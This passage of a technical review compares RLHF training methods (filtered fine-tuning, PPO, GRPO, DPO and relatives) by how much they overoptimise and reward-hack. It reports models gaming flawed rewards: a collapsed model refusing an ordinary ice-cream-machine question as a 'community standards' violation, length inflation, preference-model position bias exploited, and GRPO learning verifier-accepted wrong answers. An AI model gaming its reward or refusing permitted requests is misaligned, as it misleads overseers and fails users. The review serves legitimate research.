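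Further rounds of perfect filtered fine-tuning would move the model along the same curve. Choosing the best of 16 answers, each already the best of 16, gives the best of 256. A third round gives the best of 4,096, at a KL divergence of 7.3 nats from the original model. Gao and colleagues' curve therefore implies that repeated filtering would eventually overoptimise as well. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that even in a single selection, a larger $n$ raises both the reward model's score and the risk of hacking.

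In practice, filtered fine-tuning differs from best-of-n in several ways. A round of training may fit the selected answers badly and capture only part of best-of-n's gain. It also changes parameters that all prompts share, so the model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, as it does under PPO, and the best-of-n formula for KL no longer applies. When the reward is binary, developers often keep every correct answer instead of one per prompt, which fills the training set with easy problems. In an experiment in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), about a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter.

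### SuperHF against PPO

The most direct test of filtered fine-tuning against PPO with a learned reward model is from Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, either as released or after instruction tuning on 12,379 example answers. For each prompt, SuperHF draws 16 answers from the current model, keeps the one with the highest reward and makes one update with the loss

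$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{best}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $p_{\text{best}}$ puts all its probability on the chosen answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary supervised training. The second is a forward KL penalty, whereas the PPO runs penalised the reverse KL. Both methods trained on fresh samples, so stale data can't explain any difference between them, but they differed in the penalty as well as the update rule.

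SuperHF raised the reward more than PPO did, whether training started from the original LLaMA or the instruction-tuned model. PPO improved the instruction-tuned model's score but made no significant difference to the original LLaMA's. Fresh samples contributed to SuperHF's larger gains, since the reward tended to fall when it gathered answers to more prompts before each round of training.

Mukobi and colleagues then looked for *mode collapse*, in which a model gives much the same answer to everything. They used METEOR, a score that normally compares a machine translation with a reference translation, to measure how similar the wording was in pairs of answers from the same test dataset. SuperHF reached its highest reward without the KL term, but its answers became very similar. With $\lambda = 0.35$, the reward was slightly lower and the answers were about as similar to each other as the original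 LLaMA's.

The unpenalised model collapsed into giving much the same reply to nearly every prompt from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and to some ordinary questions. When a user asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, for example, it replied that the conversation violated "community standards" and could not continue. This is plainly reward hacking, and it came from supervised training on filtered samples.

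The study's held-out reward model is a poor gold measure, because it gave its highest scores to the run that collapsed. Mukobi and colleagues split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, using the first to train the language model and the second to test it. Both reward models started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter network and learned from the same kind of data, and they tended to score the same answer similarly. This kind of split can detect a language model that has memorised good answers to particular prompts, but not one that exploits a mistake both reward models share.

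As a more independent check, Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 640 pairs of answers from eight models, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Ratings fell for both PPO models and for the SuperHF model trained from the original LLaMA. The SuperHF model trained from the instruction-tuned version had the highest rating. By this measure, the starting model mattered at least as much for SuperHF as using SuperHF instead of PPO.

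In direct comparisons, however, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to SuperHF's 55% of the time when both started from the instruction-tuned model, and 69% when both started from the original LLaMA. These percentages are very noisy, because the 640 comparisons were divided among 28 pairs of models, or about 23 per pair. GPT-4's choices were also circular, since one model beat a second, which beat a third, which beat the first. In a separate test on models trained from Alpaca, another instruction-tuned LLaMA, GPT-4 rated answers from 0 to 10 for freedom from reward gaming. SuperHF averaged 7.27 and PPO 7.03, with standard deviations of about 2, so there was no meaningful difference.

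Weak PPO training probably explains much of SuperHF's lead in reward. In sweeps over training settings, 37% of PPO runs diverged with an exploding loss. Only 15% of PPO runs raised the reward, compared with 85% of SuperHF runs. PPO's average reward was −1.85 with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, −2.13 at 0.4 and −2.86 with no penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a penalty kept raising the proxy reward. Here it lowered the reward, which Mukobi and colleagues attribute to unstable training, so those runs failed before reward hacking could begin.

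Mukobi and colleagues spent many months and hundreds of runs tuning PPO, while SuperHF worked well from the first implementation. That is good evidence that filtered fine-tuning is easier to get working, though SuperHF took about six times as long to run. The study provides no evidence that PPO hacks more, because it doesn't compare a PPO run and a SuperHF run at the same reward with a trustworthy measure of quality.

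### Longer answers from best-of-4 training

A 2025 comparison by He and colleagues includes a better policy gradient method. They trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a much larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results with reference answers. They tested PPO, their own reward-weighted method (DAR), repeated fine-tuning on the best of four fresh samples, and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. Lengths in the table are in characters.

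| Method | Summaries: win rate | Length | Helpfulness: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 66% | 146 | 73% | 185 |
| RLOO | 80% | 162 | 88% | 379 |
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning | 98% | 409 | 88% | 502 |
| DAR | 98% | 250 | 93% | 362 |

He et al. treat long-winded answers as the sign of overoptimisation. On helpfulness, filtered fine-tuning (best-of-4) and RLOO, a policy-gradient method, had the same win rate, but the filtered model's answers were a third longer. On summaries, they were two and a half times as long as RLOO's. If length does indicate overoptimisation, filtered fine-tuning hacked more than RLOO. DAR matched or beat the filtered model's win rate with much shorter answers, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make answers this long. DAR and RLOO were both regularised towards the base model, while the best-of-4 baseline apparently wasn't, and this difference may matter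 more than the update rule.

Length is only a rough guide to reward hacking, however. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the long summaries to the reference almost every time, either because they were better or because it is also biased toward length. The table also gives each method's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show any later decline.

The order of lengths reversed in a second test. This test used a reward model trained on human preferences and started from an instruction-tuned model whose answers averaged 1,204 characters. RLOO lengthened them to 1,233, while best-of-4 fine-tuning shortened them to 1,166. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, RLOO scored 8.50 and best-of-4 fine-tuning 8.42, compared with 8.40 before training. Neither method looks badly overoptimised on these figures.

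PPO's poor results in this study are weak evidence about policy gradients in general. He and colleagues call their PPO results suboptimal, omit PPO from the second test and refer readers to other work where it succeeds.

### Filtering against GRPO on right-or-wrong answers

Many recent comparisons use mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, a form of filtered fine-tuning that repeatedly trains the model on its own correct answers. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for samples that came from a slightly older version of the model and clips its updates as PPO does. All the methods used training problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four answers sampled per problem. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

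| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO on both models and beat PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO and REINFORCE are both policy gradient methods, but they differed more from each other than GRPO did from RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE to problems where every sampled answer was wrong. Their version of REINFORCE makes all those answers less likely, which harmed training, while GRPO ignores such problems because the answers all score the same as the group's average.

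The study also found that RAFT++ moved away from the base model faster than GRPO early in training, as measured by KL, and that its accuracy rose faster too. The comparison between best-of-n and PPO would suggest that RAFT++ should drift more slowly. Filtering can lose its low KL once it becomes repeated training on fresh samples.

RAFT++ also lost *entropy*, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, much faster than GRPO. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also suggests that training only on higher-scoring answers causes this loss of entropy. When GRPO trained only on tokens from answers that scored at or above average, entropy collapsed more severely than in any other variant. Training only on tokens from answers at or below average kept entropy high.

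Chance can cause some of this loss. If a model has two equally good ways to solve a problem, a batch may happen to contain more of one. Filtered fine-tuning trains on each in proportion to how often it appears, so the more common one becomes more likely and will probably be more common in the next batch too. Over many rounds, the other can disappear even though it was just as good. GRPO avoids this drift on problems the model has mastered, because its update there is zero.

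A loss of variety could reduce reward hacking if the model settles early on honest solutions, because it is then less likely to find a rare exploit. If the model has already found an exploit, the same loss could make a return to honest solutions less likely. Xiong and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish these cases, because their benchmarks check final answers in much the same way as their training reward does.

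A single round of filtering falls much further behind. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles that apply a series of steps to a range of integers and ask for one number. The filtered models were trained on the correct answers among 192 samples per prompt, all drawn once from the base model. GRPO drew fresh samples at each of 300 steps and had no KL penalty. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for filtering on each set of training prompts and one existing recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the filtered models' results. In the table, "most likely answer" means accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token, and ranges cover three sets of training prompts.

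| Training | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Harder puzzles cut off at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| Filtering, one round | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% | 10.5–14.8% |
| GRPO | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% | 26.2–47.5% |
| GRPO, rewarded only for stating an answer | 63.7% | 60.3% | 10.5% |

After a perfect round of filtered fine-tuning, a model would always answer a training prompt correctly if the base model ever solved it. The real models fell far short of this on new puzzles, and their most likely answers were hardly better than before fine-tuning. Such a model would look resistant to reward hacking under almost any reward, because it has barely learned which answers are rewarded.

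Three rounds of filtering, each on samples from the latest model (an approach known as ReST), did better than one. With training prompts that the base model sometimes solved, ReST reached 70.1% on the test puzzles, compared with 66.9% for one round and 77.8% for GRPO. Fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. But ReST used only three refreshes, compared with 300 for GRPO, so the remaining gap may not be due to the update rule.

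GRPO also made the models' reasoning longer, and on harder puzzles up to about half of their answers ran past the length limit. The reward function counted those answers as wrong, so exceeding the limit lowered the reward and was not an exploit.

The last row of the table shows GRPO with a deliberately bad reward, which gave credit for any stated answer, right or wrong. The share of sampled outputs with a clear answer line rose from 77% to 99%, while the accuracy of the most likely answer fell by 3.6 points. Sampled accuracy still rose more than it did with filtering on correct answers, probably because the model now finished its work and stated a result. These figures come from one run, and Chaudhry didn't train a filtered model on the same bad reward, so they don't allow a direct comparison of hacking between the two methods.

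When the checker accepts wrong answers, GRPO can make a model much worse within a few hundred samples. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each raised the share of responses that a flawed checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repetitions.

One perfect round of filtering would keep every accepted response and discard the rest, so correct responses and hacks would grow by the same factor. If every prompt had the average starting rates, correct responses would rise from 30.5% to about 44%, and the rest would be hacks. An exact exponential tilt would also preserve the ratio between the two, because both earn the same reward. GRPO instead shifted the ratio far towards hacks. The plain gradient favours outputs that are already common, and hacks outnumbered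 correct responses at the start. A shortcut that works on many prompts may also be easier for a network to learn than a separate correct solution to each.

Filtered fine-tuning would avoid both effects only if it fitted its samples exactly. If it took one gradient step on each fresh batch, its expected update would point in the same direction as basic REINFORCE's, as Russo's result implies, and it would favour common hacks in the same way.

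## Does DPO avoid reward hacking by doing without a reward model?

DPO does not avoid reward hacking. It trains no separate reward model, but its loss uses the language model as one, so any mistake in that implicit reward model directly affects what the language model writes. DPO, IPO and SLiC can all make a model better at first and then worse as it moves away from its starting point, sometimes within the first pass through the data. It is less clear whether they do worse than online training. Online training did better in one careful comparison, but in another it gained almost nothing because the model learned to exploit a poor reward model.

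### The reward hidden in the loss

In the DPO loss, the quantity

$$\hat r(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

takes the place that the reward has in the loss for an ordinary reward model. Researchers call it the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for answers that training has made less likely.

An ordinary reward model can badly overrate a strange answer without harm, as long as the language model never produces that answer. DPO lacks this protection, because raising an answer's implicit reward means making the language model more likely to produce it.

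The loss depends only on the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset holds one pair, in which people preferred the first answer to the second. The third answer never appears. With $\tau = 1$, four possible states of the model compare as follows.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unlisted answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
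| Base model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Hoped-for result | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Bad result, same loss | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.29 |
| Bad result, lower loss | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.10 |

The hoped-for result and the first bad one have the same loss because the preferred answer is three times as likely as the rejected one in both. The last row has the lowest loss, even though both listed answers have lost most of their probability to an answer that nobody judged. IPO's fixed target for the margin doesn't solve this, because if the target were a factor of three, the hoped-for result and the first bad one would both meet it exactly.

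The loss permits these bad results, but training does not always produce them. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every answer, DPO would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's and leave the unlisted answer's unchanged, so the preferred answer would become more common. Real networks share parameters between answers, so training on one pair can also change the scores of other answers. In an extreme case, suppose the model can adjust only how strongly it favours long answers, and the rejected answer is one sentence long, the preferred answer two and the unlisted answer five. DPO can then widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers only by favouring length, which raises the unlisted answer's score most. By the time the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, the preferred answer's probability has dropped from 40% to 9% and the rejected answer's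 from 40% to 3%, while the unlisted answer's has risen from 20% to 88%.

A separate reward model that scored answers only by length would lead to the same error. If it were fitted to the same pair with the same margin, then used for KL-penalised reinforcement learning with $\tau = 1$, the result would also be 88%. But developers can test a separate reward model on new answers, or cap its scores, before training against it.

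Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a dataset of preference pairs fixes only some differences between implicit rewards and covers a minuscule part of all possible answers. Many different models can therefore reach the same minimum loss, including some that put a lot of probability on answers outside the data. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to choose one of three actions at each step, first with supervised training on three sequences of actions and then with a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the training data. The results varied a lot between runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

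### An early peak

In their main experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one pass through about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\tau$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written summaries. The models' win rate stands in for the gold reward.

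For all three losses, the win rate rises and then falls as KL from the base model increases. Small values of $\tau$ let the model move furthest from the base model, and in those runs the win rate was usually best after only a quarter of the data, then fell while KL kept rising. This happened during a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain it.

At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, performed worse and began to overoptimise almost at once. Models trained with IPO overoptimised less than those trained with DPO or SLiC and moved less at the same $\tau$, and the 6.9B IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO's fixed target for the margin therefore seems to help in practice, even though it can't rule out the bad results in the three-answer example.

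For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated much with the win rate, so a developer watching the loss fall could easily miss that the summaries were getting worse.

Length explains part of the problem. The 1B model's implicit rewards followed answer length much more closely than the larger models' did, which fits the idea that a weak model extrapolates from simple features. But adding a length correction to the 2.8B model's training didn't remove the hump, and may have made it more pronounced, so the models must have been exploiting something else as well.

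Rafailov and colleagues also found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO describes these curves well. But the formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fits about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that DPO behaves like PPO. The experiment included no online method, so it can't show whether DPO overoptimises more or less than online methods do.

### One loss, two sources of answers

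Tang and colleagues did make that comparison, following Gao and colleagues' design with a gold preference model of 11 billion parameters. A preference model takes two answers together and predicts which is better. The gold model relabelled the pairs in four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots side by side. The models they trained had 770 million parameters.

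Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs:

$$\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the main setting, the loss reaches zero when the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Online training used the same loss, but at each step the current model generated two new answers, and a 770-million-parameter preference model, trained on the same relabelled pairs, chose the preferred one. Online and offline training therefore differed in the source of their labels as well as their answers, which should have favoured offline training because its labels came directly from the gold model.

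The gold model then compared each trained model's responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. Both kinds of training overoptimised on all four datasets. At equal KL, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs.

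During online training, the learned preference model became less accurate as the model being trained moved away from the original data, which probably explains part of the later decline. The preference model also kept a slight bias towards answers in one of the two positions, which online training easily exploited. Tang and colleagues avoided this by having it judge every pair in both orders.

### Shuffled data and better data

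Online training may do better simply because the model trains on a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its labels, as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the model starts from the same place and makes the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, even though the model trained on the same answers. The shuffled version came close to online training only on the Chatbot Arena data.

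A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest model, as long as the current model might plausibly write them. If it would hardly ever write either answer in a pair, training can widen the margin between them without improving the answers it does write.

Better answers didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues took the final model from online training, had it write both answers to each prompt, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the base model, even though the answers came from a much better model than any that offline training produced. Pairs with at least one answer from the base model helped more. This supports the same explanation, since the good answers were far from anything the model would write at the start of training.

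They also tried filtered fine-tuning with best-of-2, which only trains the model to copy the better answer of each pair. Fresh samples still beat the original dataset on most tasks, but shuffling the online data made no difference, whereas order had mattered with the loss that makes rejected answers less likely. This fits the earlier point that making answers less likely is safer when the model generates its own samples.

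These experiments also show the pattern in the bottom half of the three-answer table. The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely during every kind of training, most sharply offline. The offline models learned to rank 60–70% of the pairs correctly, while the online models stayed around 50%, but they did so largely by making the preferred answers unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely.

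This fall isn't by itself a sign of failure. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if supervised fine-tuning has already taught the base model to write answers like the preferred ones, the average log-probability of the preferred answers must fall as the model moves away from the base model, because the fall approximates the forward KL. In their experiments, the win rate rose at first while these probabilities were falling, so some of the lost probability must have gone to better answers that weren't in the dataset. But the loss doesn't control which answers gain that probability.

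Tang and colleagues didn't test PPO, and all their models were small by current standards. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly in models of 3 and 11 billion parameters but didn't close. Because they compared the methods only at equal KL, offline training's lower win rate may partly reflect drift from the starting model that didn't improve responses, rather than exploitation of errors in the data.

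### When online training does worse

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. For the offline runs, the base model generated several answers to each of 120,000 prompts. The answer the judge scored highest became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected answer.

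They ran online training once with the gold judge as the reward and once with a reward model trained on the offline pairs. They used two online methods. One was RLOO, the form of REINFORCE described earlier, and the other was their own RPO-bwd, a relative of DPO that trains the implicit rewards of four answers to match the scores those answers received. The table gives win rates against the base model, as decided by the gold judge.

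| Method | Source of reward | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | gold labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO-bwd | gold scores | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO-bwd | gold judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RLOO | gold judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO-bwd | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online RLOO | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Online training with the learned reward model was barely better than no training. A plot of the scores shows why, as the learned reward kept rising during training while the gold reward fell, which is overoptimisation in the strict sense. The scores in the table are also inflated, because Sun and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its gold reward.

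The RPO-bwd rows show that fresh answers helped in Sun and colleagues' experiment, as Tang and colleagues would predict, and that the learned reward model caused the harm. The 8B model gained 8 points when fresh answers replaced fixed ones with the gold judge still in place, then lost 21 when a learned reward model replaced the gold judge. The 70B model gained 9 points and then lost 33. On images, Flow-DPO also did better with fresh samples than with fixed ones, in a test where the trained reward was also the measure of success.

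Both findings can hold, because online training has to learn a reward model before it can benefit from fresh answers, and the result depends on whether that benefit outweighs the harm from the model's errors. It did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. It isn't clear why the learned reward model was so much worse in the other case. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the 70B model gained even less than the 8B one. Pairs that compare the best of several answers with a random one may teach only coarse distinctions, or a preference model may do better because it reads both answers together. Sun and colleagues conclude only that simple training on the preference pairs probably isn't enough, and leave better training methods to later work.

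They also state that a few rounds of offline training, with new samples each round, are much less likely to produce reward hacking than continuous online training, but they didn't test this. Their plot of reward hacking includes only online runs. Their repeated offline runs did improve steadily, with the 8B model's win rate rising from 68% to 76% to 83% over three rounds of DPO. But the gold judge labelled the new answers each time, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

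The claim may still be right for a few rounds, since the model has fewer chances to find an exploit and build on it. But if the same flawed reward model labelled every round, the effects of its flaws would accumulate, as they do in repeated reward-weighted training. Unlike a fixed reward model, people who label each round can reject new exploits. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated offline training for developers who can afford to collect new labels every round, and online training for those who have a strong reward model or a reliable automatic test.

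### Answers the data don't cover

The three-answer example has a formal counterpart in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which proves that DPO needs stronger assumptions about *coverage* than online reinforcement learning does. Coverage is how well the base model's answers represent those a trained model might give. The paper measures it by the largest value of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model $\pi$ to its probability under the base model $\pi_0$. The guarantee for DPO requires a limit on this ratio for every model that training could produce, while the guarantee for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty requires a limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the base model.

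Their proof also uses three answers, one of which the base model never produces. Suppose DPO underrates the reward of each of the other two by 0.01. With $\tau = 0.1$, each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have. Probabilities must add up to one, so the remaining 10% goes to the third answer, and the reverse KL is infinite. An implicit reward can therefore be almost exactly right on everything in the data and still lead the model to write something the base model never would.

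Reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures the penalty on the model's own answers. The argument is short. The trained model must do at least as well as the base model on reward minus penalty, and the base model pays no penalty. The penalty therefore can't exceed the gain in reward. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \frac{2R}{\tau}$$

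The guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible model, and it fails if the reward model's scores have no limit, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Even with scores between −1 and 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, it allows a KL of 20 nats. That is enough for a model to go from producing an exploit one time in a million to producing it every time, which takes 13.8 nats. DPO's KL, meanwhile, can become very large but not infinite, because a real language model gives every string at least a tiny probability.

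A developer may also want DPO to shift probability to answers outside the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that if reward depends on features the dataset covers well, DPO can make the best answer more likely even when it appears in no pair and every answer in the dataset becomes less likely. The three-answer model that could adjust only length would have done well if people had actually wanted the longest answer.

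Their practical remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers, which need no labels or reward model. The results below are for summarisation with Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
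| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and had a higher win rate, so at least part of DPO's disadvantage comes from constraining the model only on answers in the dataset. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which suggests that fresh samples help online training in other ways besides keeping the model close to the reference.

### Is a KL penalty too weak?

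Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is the wrong regularizer for offline training. They instead propose the χ² divergence, which rises much more steeply when training makes a rare answer common.

The case for it rests on how errors carry over from the base model to the trained one. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned reward, which may be small on average over the base model's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error over the trained model's answers:

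$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

In the earlier example, the base model produces the exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores 10 although it is worth nothing. If the reward is otherwise correct, the second square root is only 0.01. If training then raises the exploit's share to 10%, the KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, but the χ² divergence is large enough to make the first square root 100. The average error can therefore be as large as 1, and it is exactly 1 because a tenth of the answers are overrated by 10.

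Huang and colleagues turn this into a method called χPO by changing one term of the DPO loss. Where DPO uses $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, χPO uses

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

and it also clips the resulting margin. The added ratio grows far faster than the logarithm, so the model can reach a given margin with a much smaller increase in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the ideal KL-penalised model can make an answer up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as common. With the χ² term, the limit is of the order of 11. A one-in-a-million exploit could reach about 2% of answers in the first case and about 0.001% in the second.

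Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover, even if the data cover other answers badly. They also construct a problem in which DPO learns extremely slowly at every setting of $\tau$. On that problem, increasing the data from a thousand pairs to a million halves DPO's error and divides χPO's by about 32. Since both methods learn from the same pairs, Huang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm, and not just missing information, is at least partly responsible for offline overoptimisation.

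They tested χPO on summarisation, and the table gives its win rates and DPO's.

| $\tau$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform about equally with one pass and $\tau = 0.05$, which are normal settings for DPO. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates settings that ruin DPO. This is partly by design, because the same $\tau$ constrains χPO more strongly. A comparison at equal KL or equal movement would show whether χPO also gains more from the same amount of movement. χPO still overoptimises to some extent, as its win rate at $\tau = 0.05$ fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

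### A smaller set of policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) sets out a more basic puzzle that neither of these theories settles. A reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do, and sampling from the language model doesn't add any. The paper proves that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, and training is perfect, DPO and reinforcement learning produce the same policy. The length example is a small case of this result.

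They didn't in the paper's experiments, which all used the DPO loss, again on Reddit summaries. For the version with fresh answers, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
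| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on fresh answers, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on fresh answers, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline DPO brought the 1.4B model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. The reward model had learned something that DPO had failed to learn from the same pairs.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model quickly finds a simple rule that fits the pairs. Training on fresh answers then considers only policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well by coincidence. As evidence, the paper reports that a reward model much smaller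 than the language model picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

If this explanation is right, fresh answers should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. The paper tests this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, and the win rate was 21.9% with offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round on fresh answers. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that the model never saw. Fresh answers didn't help there either, and the score was 0.352 with them and 0.354 without.

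Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage theory also predicts that the gap would shrink. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it wasn't given, so it was probably a poor reward model, and Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that online training gains little from a poor reward model.

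Even if the explanation is right, online training isn't safer in every case. A preference for simple rules helps when the simplest rule that fits the pairs is close to what people want. If the simplest rule is "longer is better", the reward model will learn that quickly too, and online training will then search only among policies that write the longest answers.

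## Is distance from the base model a good guide to reward hacking?

Distance from the base model is a poor guide to reward hacking on its own. A very small KL divergence limits how often a model can do something the base model rarely did, but many trained models have moved too far for that limit to rule anything out. A model can also move far from the base model by changing its style, without exploiting the reward. KL penalties reduced hacking in recent language-model experiments, in one case to zero, but they sometimes also kept the model from fully learning what it was supposed to learn.

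### Reinforcement learning that stayed closer

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that policy gradients moved the model less far from the base model than supervised training did, even though they raised the proxy reward further in many of the experiments described so far. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained some models with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct written answers to the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models with equal accuracy on the new task.

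At equal accuracy, the GRPO models kept nearly all their ability on unrelated tests of common sense, knowledge and programming. The supervised models lost much more of their earlier ability (*catastrophic forgetting*), most sharply after training on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared distances on the chemistry questions, where GRPO reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. They measured the forward KL on prompts from the new task. A curve predicting forgetting from this divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation among the language models.

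A small experiment with handwritten digits suggests why GRPO stayed close to the base model. The network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind, so there were many equally correct ways to respond. GRPO led to correct answers near the network's original ones, while supervised training moved the network towards the labels the researchers had chosen, such as 0 for every even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than GRPO did.

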